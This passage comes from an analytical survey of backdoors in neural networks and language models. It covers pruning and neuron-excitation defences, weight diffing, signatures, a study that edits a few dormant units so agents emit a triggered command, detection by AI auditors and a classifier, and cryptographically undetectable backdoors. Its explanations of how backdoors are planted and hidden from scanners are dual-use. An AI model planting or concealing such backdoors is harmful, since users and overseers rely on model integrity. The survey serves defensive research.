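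In a network with a patch trigger, the maps that changed most when the patch appeared tended to have high scores. On CIFAR-10, pruning by this score cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell by 1 point. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

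However, the right cut-off varies between network designs. A value of about 9 was best for VGG-16 but did not work for the other networks, and a defender without the trigger cannot directly check the choice. The score also depends on how a unit's read and write weights are scaled, which can differ between networks that compute the same function.

In the same comparison, Wu and Wang's method left backdoors with an average success rate of 18% on both datasets. Most of the CIFAR-10 average came from one backdoor, which shifts every class to the next and still worked 86% of the time. The CIFAR-10 figures may be unreliable, because the accuracy and success rate given for Wu and Wang's method on three of the seven backdoors match those of an unrelated defence to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

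### Exciting one unit at a time

An inspector can also raise a unit's activation directly and watch the output. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) do this in *ABS*, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, which they named after the use of electric currents to study brains. For a clean image, they hold all other units in the layer at their normal values, set one unit to a range of activations, and run the remaining layers each time. They suspect a unit if some activation makes the network give one particular answer, whatever the image shows.

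In the four-unit network, setting D to 2 adds 10 to y and turns every answer into "yes". This happens in the clean network as well as the tampered one, because the effect depends only on D's write weight, which is 5 in both. Excitation alone shows what a unit could do if something activated it, so the test must also include a check for whether any input can activate it.

Setting x3 to 1 is enough for the tampered D, but the original D would need x1 + x2 to equal 5, which is impossible if the inputs stay between 0 and 1. The second step therefore distinguishes the two networks, provided the search is allowed to change x3. An inspector who searched only ordinary inputs would judge both networks untampered.

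In the first step, Liu, Lee and colleagues use a score that filters out many normal units. For each possible answer, they define a unit's lift as the smallest rise in that answer's score across all the images when the unit is excited, because a general trigger should work on every image. If exciting a unit raises the score for "airplane" by 5 on one image, 4 on another and 0.1 on a third, its lift for "airplane" is only 0.1. They then rank units by the gap between their largest and second-largest lifts, because a unit that raises several answers together probably represents a feature those classes share.

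For each of the ten highest-ranked units, they then search for a small pattern that excites the unit while changing the others in its layer as little as possible. They add the pattern to held-out images and count how often the network gives the suspected answer. If it does so for nearly all of the images, they treat the network as backdoored.

The tests covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, with one clean image per class. In nearly all the backdoored networks, adding the recovered pattern produced the target answer on at least 90% of images, and the lowest rate was 77%. The highest rate in the clean networks was 80%, for two designs trained on CIFAR-10. One of these patterns looked like antlers, and adding it made the network answer "deer". Most deer in the training images have antlers, so the network had learned a legitimate feature strong enough to override the rest of the image.

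In the small network, setting x1 to 0 silences A and turns every answer into "no", even without tampering, because the network is supposed to answer "no" when x1 is off. An automatic test for patterns that always produce the same answer can't distinguish this from a trigger, so someone has to judge whether the feature belongs to the task.

Exciting units can reveal a backdoor in a unit that is often active on ordinary inputs, which a test that looks for silent units would miss. For example, the version of A that computes ReLU(x1 + 10·x3) never exceeds 1 on ordinary inputs. Setting its output to 10 makes every answer "yes", and the search would find that x3 = 1 produces an activation of at least 10.

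The method looks for one unit that can strongly change the output by itself, and for a trigger that works on any image. Liu, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor spread over several units might escape detection. They trained networks to spread or mute the trigger's effect in three ways and still detected all of them, but they had to examine 40 candidate units instead of 10. One could in principle search groups of units, but the number of groups grows very quickly, as in joint ablation.

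Neural Cleanse, an earlier tool, searches for triggers without looking at individual units. With one image per class, it detected at most 33% of the backdoors that use an added pattern in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, while excitation detected at least 98%. With all the training images, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 78% in most of these networks. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to fail, so smaller triggers would have narrowed the gap.

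Finally, Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing whether anyone had tampered with them. A pattern made one age-estimating network label 88% of test images "25 to 32". The highest figure among the other fourteen age networks was 57%. They called the network suspicious, or at least faulty, but could not confirm tampering because it had no known backdoor to check against.

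### Pruning defences on language models

These methods do not carry over easily to language models. Fine-Pruning ranks units by average activation, which makes sense for ReLU units because their activations are never negative. But a gated unit that is 5 on half of all tokens and −5 on the rest averages zero, even though it may be important. A defender would at least have to average the absolute activations instead.

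Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the older defences assume the trigger selects one answer from a fixed list. In a model that writes text, the trigger redirects a whole sequence of words, so an inspector has no single output score to watch.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) suggests that the gains from pruning may be small even when the language model is only a classifier. The paper compares six ways of choosing which attention heads, rather than units, to remove. Although the title refers to LLMs, the model was BERT, which is small by current standards. BERT had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. One backdoor responded to an unusual sentence structure and another to a style of writing, such as that of the Bible, and both made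 BERT label negative reviews as positive.

The table shows how often this happened after each defence, with the spread over repeated runs. The pruned models also received ordinary fine-tuning.

| Defence | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| Best of the six pruning methods | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |

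Pruning beat the higher learning rate by 1.7 points in one case and 0.1 in the other, both well within the spread, though its results varied less from run to run and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was slightly higher. The best method also differed between the two backdoors, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use these results to choose a method.

Some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor. The models were right on about 92% of ordinary reviews, and rewriting a review in biblical style probably makes it harder for any model to judge. Without a clean model's error rate on the same rewritten reviews, it is unclear how close 28% is to complete removal.

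Li and colleagues report much better results with a method for models that generate text. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The method searches for tokens that have the same effect as the trigger, then prunes the units most closely connected with that effect. They report that in six open models it lowered the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, which would bring a rate of 70% below 3.5%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. The method changed 0.1% of the units, which would be about 450 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B.

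This approach is more promising than pruning quiet units, because the defender first recovers something that behaves like the trigger and can then see which units respond to it. The search need not find the exact trigger, since words that differed from the original also set off the backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Li and colleagues also report that one backdoor in Llama-2 worked on 33 of 50 requests with the trigger at the start of the prompt but on only 9 of 50 with it at the end, although they conclude that the trigger's position hardly matters. A search that tried candidate triggers only at the end of a prompt could have underestimated that backdoor.

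The 95% figure comes from the method's inventors, so it calls for the same caution as Fine-Pruning's early results. Fine-Pruning looked much weaker when other researchers chose the backdoors. The models tested are also several generations old. In a convincing test, one group would plant backdoors in some of the models, and a second group would try to remove them without knowing which models were clean.

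### What pruning can delete by mistake

Every method that deletes units based on ordinary data risks removing rare but legitimate functions, such as detecting German, which one unit in Pythia 70M does. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 on one input in a thousand and zero otherwise, so its average is 0.01. Another unit has an activation of 0.05 on every input and contributes nothing useful. Fine-Pruning deletes the first unit before the second because its average activation is lower.

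The accuracy limit gives little protection, because losing a rare function hardly changes overall accuracy. In the face recognition network, each of the 1,283 people accounts for about 0.08% of the test images. The network could stop recognising 51 people altogether, and still recognise everyone else as well as before, with a loss of only 4 percentage points. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened.

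Fine-tuning can restore a lost function only if the clean data contain examples of it. With 500 images for ten classes, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, the defender has about 50 images per class and probably none of the rarer cases. Scoring by sensitivity doesn't solve this problem, since a unit that responds to something rare may also have large read weights or lie close to its threshold. Li and colleagues report 97% of normal performance for a language model, but this is an average over general benchmarks, which could easily leave out a minor language.

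Removing units can also activate a backdoor if the backdoor is tied to their absence, as Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) showed in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*.

An owner who finds a suspicious quiet unit can first search for inputs that activate it, as in the second step of Artificial Brain Stimulation. For the German unit, the search should turn up German words, and the owner can decide to keep the unit. For a planted unit, it might turn up a meaningless phrase that always leads to the same behaviour. Searching is harder in text than in images, because a program can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient towards a stronger activation, but it can only replace a token with a different one.

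## Finding tampering in the weights, and the limits of doing so

Removing and exciting units both require running the network, but an owner can also look for tampering by inspecting the weights. This is fairly easy with a trusted copy of the original model, because any tampering appears as a difference between the two files. Without an original, the owner must judge whether some of the weights look unnatural, and no one has a complete description of what natural weights look like.

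### Comparing with a trusted original

If a model file should be identical to the original, comparing their hashes is enough. But many users run a version that someone has fine-tuned, quantised or merged with another model, so most of its weights legitimately differ from the original's. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a version's weights with those of the model it supposedly comes from. Fine-tuning and quantisation change many weights slightly, whereas the backdoors in their study changed a few units a lot. Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

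The owner has to compare each unit separately. Suppose a layer has 12,000 units, each with weights of total size 1. Fine-tuning changes every unit's weights by 0.05, and an attacker changes the weights of seven units by 1. The squared changes from fine-tuning add up to 12,000 × 0.05² = 30, and the attacker adds about 7. An owner who looked only at the total might conclude that the fine-tuning had been slightly heavier than expected. A unit-by-unit comparison would show that seven units had changed twenty times as much as the rest.

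Quantisation by simple rounding is easier to check, because no weight should move by more than half the distance between two neighbouring permitted values. The owner can also quantise the trusted original with the same settings and compare the results.

Such comparisons can still mislead. A developer may legitimately make a large change to a small part of a model, for example to correct a single fact. An attacker can also swap the positions of units, along with their weights, without changing the network's outputs, so the owner should match up the units before comparing weights. And the owner needs the right original to compare against, but the uploader may have misstated which model that is.

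### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that also list a model's earlier versions and the fine-tuning it has had. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that no one has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If an employee plants a backdoor before the company signs the file, the signature will still be valid. Checking the signature when the file arrives also can't detect a change that someone makes later on the owner's server.

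A signature covers only the files that the developer signed. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in a sparse autoencoder instead of the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's running vector into features that are easier to interpret, then rebuilds the vector from them. Researchers sometimes insert one into a model while it runs to steer it, and the later layers then receive the rebuilt vector. The attack altered only the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the vector. It made three language models add an unrequested line to the programs they wrote. In one version, they were meant to add the line only when the prompt contained a certain cue, such as a year. The language models' weights never changed, so their hashes and signatures would still match.

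### Six or seven edited units

The Microsoft study by Zeng and colleagues is the most direct test of whether dormant units can hide a backdoor in a current language model. They considered an attacker who can change a model's weights but not the software around it. The models worked as agents, meaning the software ran the commands they wrote. The backdoor made a model write a fixed command when the trigger appeared. In most experiments, this command only printed a short piece of text.

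All the edited units were in the last feed-forward block. Zeng and colleagues called a set of units dormant if silencing all of them at once barely changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary inputs, as measured by average KL divergence. Choosing the units that contributed least to the running vector instead gave a much higher divergence for sets of the same size.

The number of units needed was about the same as the number of tokens in the command. The table shows results for a trigger that appeared while the agent was working.

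| Model | Units edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Triggered cases with the full command | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.018 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Nemotron has more than 12,000 units in that block. The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. Making Qwen write a command in the formats of different agent programs was more demanding and took many more units. Zeng and colleagues edited 60, and the complete command was correct in 26%, 75% and 40% of triggered cases for the three programs they tested.

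The success rates in the table come from recorded sessions in which the experimenters supplied the correct earlier tokens of the command at each step. When Nemotron wrote freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of triggered cases. But with the trigger that appeared during the work, it also produced the command in 0.14% of cases without a trigger (about 3 of 2,169). At that rate, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day would reveal the tampering about once a day by producing the command without a trigger.

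The choice of trigger also limits what these results show about concealment. For triggers that appeared during the agent's work, Zeng and colleagues chose common strings such as "django" and "yml", which occurred in about half of the recorded agent sessions. This made the success rate easy to measure, but an owner testing such an agent would see the strange command almost immediately. Their other trigger, a fixed sentence added to the user's request, is better for studying a backdoor that ordinary testing would miss.

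### What changed on ordinary tasks

Zeng and colleagues say that benchmarks do not reveal the backdoor. They compared the unedited Qwen model with two edited versions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.7% | 65.8% | 41 of 88 |
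| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 37 of 88 |
| Edited, trigger during the work | 60.4% | 65.8% | 37 of 88 |

The Terminal-Bench results don't show that the edits were harmless. The models attempted each task only once, so a drop of four tasks, or 4.5 percentage points, could easily be chance. If the runs were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The results are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 10 points.

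An owner would also need to know the unedited model's score to notice a drop of this size. Published scores might help, but they often come from different test settings.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had seen no attackers using the technique when it published the study. Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, found the central idea in February 2026.

### Searching for the edit without an original

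Zeng and colleagues then tested whether AI auditors could recognise edited checkpoints without seeing the originals. The test used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had up to two hours per checkpoint to inspect the weights and run the model. The auditors had no information about the trigger, the command or the location of any edit, and could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

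| Auditor | Actual state | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits but never labeled a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 usually gave a verdict, but it labeled 41% of the edited checkpoints clean, along with 93% of the unedited ones. A "clean" label from Opus 5.5 therefore lowers the odds of tampering by only a little more than half.

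An audit can easily look better than it is. In an earlier trial, one session of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited checkpoint of Nemotron, and another examined an unedited one. The first session found all seven edited units, but its instructions happened to name one of them as an example. The second mistook a naturally extreme activation for evidence of tampering.

Zeng and colleagues also built a simple classifier that uses five measurements of the weights in the last feed-forward block. Three of them concern the unit with the largest write weights:

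- *Read alignment* is how closely the unit's two sets of read weights point in the same direction.
- *Token alignment* is how closely its write weights point towards a single output token.
- *Write size* is how unusually large its write weights are.

An AI model's analysis suggested the other two measurements, which scan every unit in the block. *Size product* multiplies the sizes of each unit's three sets of weights to find extreme values. *Rank agreement* identifies units whose three sets are all among the largest or smallest in the block.

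Zeng and colleagues fitted the classifier on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Read alignment | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 |
| Write size | 25 | 5 |
| All three of these | 28 | 3 |
| Size product | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 |
| Both of these | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

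There is a mathematical reason why such an edit leaves traces. The common gate function never returns a number larger in size than its input. The length of a gated unit's contribution to the running vector is therefore at most

‖a‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖w‖ × ‖x‖²,

where a and u are the unit's two sets of read weights, w is its list of write weights and x is its input. If x has length 10 and the unit needs a contribution of length 50 to force its token, the product of the three weight sizes must be at least 0.5. The unit will stand out if the other units in the block all have products below 0.1. Rescaling the read and write weights against each other does not hide it, because the product stays the same. Weight decay could make a planted unit stand out more by shrinking the weights of units that were idle in training.

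The bound gives less protection when the edit is spread across many units. In this example, ten units that contributed equally in the same direction would each need a product of only 0.05. Zeng and colleagues prove that the guaranteed size of the largest product is inversely proportional to the number of units, but they did not test whether spreading the edit would defeat their classifier.

Microsoft announced a different scanner in February 2026, described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). It extracts text that a model has memorised and looks for phrases that disturb the model's attention and outputs in the way triggers do. This makes sense for backdoors created by training on poisoned text, because models tend to memorise some of that text, but a direct edit to a few units might leave no such text.

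### What the detection rates are worth

The classifier flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. Both percentages come from small samples. The classifier flagged 3 of the 31 clean checkpoints, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

The edited checkpoints were also much alike. Each combination of base model and trigger type supplied 19 checkpoints, 18 of which differed from each other only in the settings used to refine the edit. Splitting them at random put very similar checkpoints in both the training and test sets. A harder test would leave one base model out of the training set, or use edits designed by someone else.

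Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects, in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues also did not test whether pruning would remove the backdoor, although dormant units are obvious candidates for pruning.

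Even if these rates held everywhere, most alarms would be false as long as tampering is rare. If 1 in every 1,000 checkpoints had a backdoor of this kind, a hub with 100,000 checkpoints would have 100 tampered ones and 99,900 clean ones.

| Detector | Tampered checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement classifier | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
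| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8% |

The figure for Astra is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 103 cases. Given the false-alarm rates that are plausible after that result, the share of alarms that are true could be anywhere from about 1% to 75%.

The classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be true. A stricter cut-off might achieve this, but it would miss more edits. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing more than 3,000 clean checkpoints with no false alarms.

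The classifier could still help the hub decide which checkpoints to examine first. An alarm raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the hub would have to compare only the flagged checkpoints, about a tenth of the total, with trusted originals. In an investigation where the probability of tampering was already 50%, the same alarm would raise it to about 90%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

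Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that certain simple networks can contain backdoors that no efficient program could find, provided that some well-known mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe. If they are, even better scanners cannot find every backdoor.

One method of planting a backdoor works with any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, and changes the classifier's answer if it is. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the program can read all the weights. Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor would therefore fail, but an inspector might still recognise the component that checks signatures.

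For two kinds of network with one hidden layer, even inspecting the weights does not reveal tampering. In the first, the units apply a cosine function to randomly weighted sums, and training adjusts only the output weights. The proof for this network assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

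The other network has ReLU units with random read weights. It averages their activations and compares the average with a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. An honest trainer draws the read weights from a normal distribution that varies equally in all directions, while a dishonest trainer uses one that varies slightly more along a secret direction involving only a few of the inputs. Telling the two distributions apart is a version of the sparse PCA problem. Sparse PCA is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is assumed to be hard. In that problem, the task is to tell whether someone has hidden a small group of fully connected points in a random network of points.

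The trigger adds the secret direction to the input. Suppose there are 10,000 units and ordinary inputs have length 1, so the sums inside the units have standard deviation 1. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), which here is about 0.40. In an untampered network, a trigger of length 1 raises σ to √2 and the average to 0.56. In a tampered network, where the variance along the secret direction is 1.5 instead of 1, the trigger raises the average to 0.63. The average varies randomly by only about 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.6 the trigger changes the answer only in the tampered network.

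Every unit carries a small part of this backdoor, so it does not need a dormant unit. About half the units are active on any ordinary input. Ablating one unit changes the average by a ten-thousandth of that unit's activation, whether or not there is a backdoor. A tester therefore can't find the backdoor by looking for a dormant unit or a single unit that controls the answer.

This network is not much use as a classifier, because all ordinary inputs of length 1 give an average close to 0.40. Goldwasser and colleagues present it to illustrate the idea and did not try to optimise it. In both kinds of network, the hidden layer keeps its random read weights, which ordinary training would change. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors would survive such training.

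The proofs concern whether anyone can distinguish a network with dishonestly drawn weights from one with honestly drawn weights. They do not rule out finding a backdoor by comparing the network with a trusted original, but no original exists here because the trainer drew the tampered weights from the start. A client could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them.

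Another precaution is to average the network's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. This works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and too much noise worsens the answers on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training which installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is a way of learning that rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. But those examples must contain the trigger, and an owner who suspects nothing is unlikely to have them. The result also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or rigged random numbers.

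### Attempts to extend the proof to modern networks

Two papers from May 2026 try to apply the ReLU construction to networks that people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a proof for already trained networks, based on the hardness of sparse PCA. The attacker adds random noise to the weights and hides the backdoor in it. The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish this network from one with only the noise added. It doesn't rule out that an inspector could notice the noise or tell the altered network from the original.

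In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make this objection and take a different approach. They worked with ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on ordinary photographs and three kinds of medical image. They strengthened a direction the network already used to distinguish two classes, so that a trigger could push images from one class into the other. The finished network had the usual architecture and differed from the clean one only in the output layer.

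Eggen and colleagues do not prove that this backdoor is undetectable. The weights of a trained network don't follow the simple distribution that the original proof requires, and the planted direction is no longer random. An inspector could estimate it by comparing how the network represents pairs of classes, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to try. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the inspector still couldn't tell a planted direction from one that training had strengthened. They limit this conjecture to inspectors who have no clean model and can't train one.

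Their experiments give the conjecture only partial support. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images, but in some cases it worked almost as well on the clean network. In the Vision Transformer, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% for one pair of classes, but only from 96% to 100% for another. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3 points in the Vision Transformer and by up to 9 in ResNet18. Eggen and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is roughly true for the Vision Transformer but not for ResNet18.

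They also report that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. Neural Cleanse, the tool that searches for triggers, found none of the backdoors. But limiting the size of the largest weights cut one ResNet18 backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 5%. The same trigger fooled the clean network 27% of the time, so the defence removed most of what the backdoor had added.
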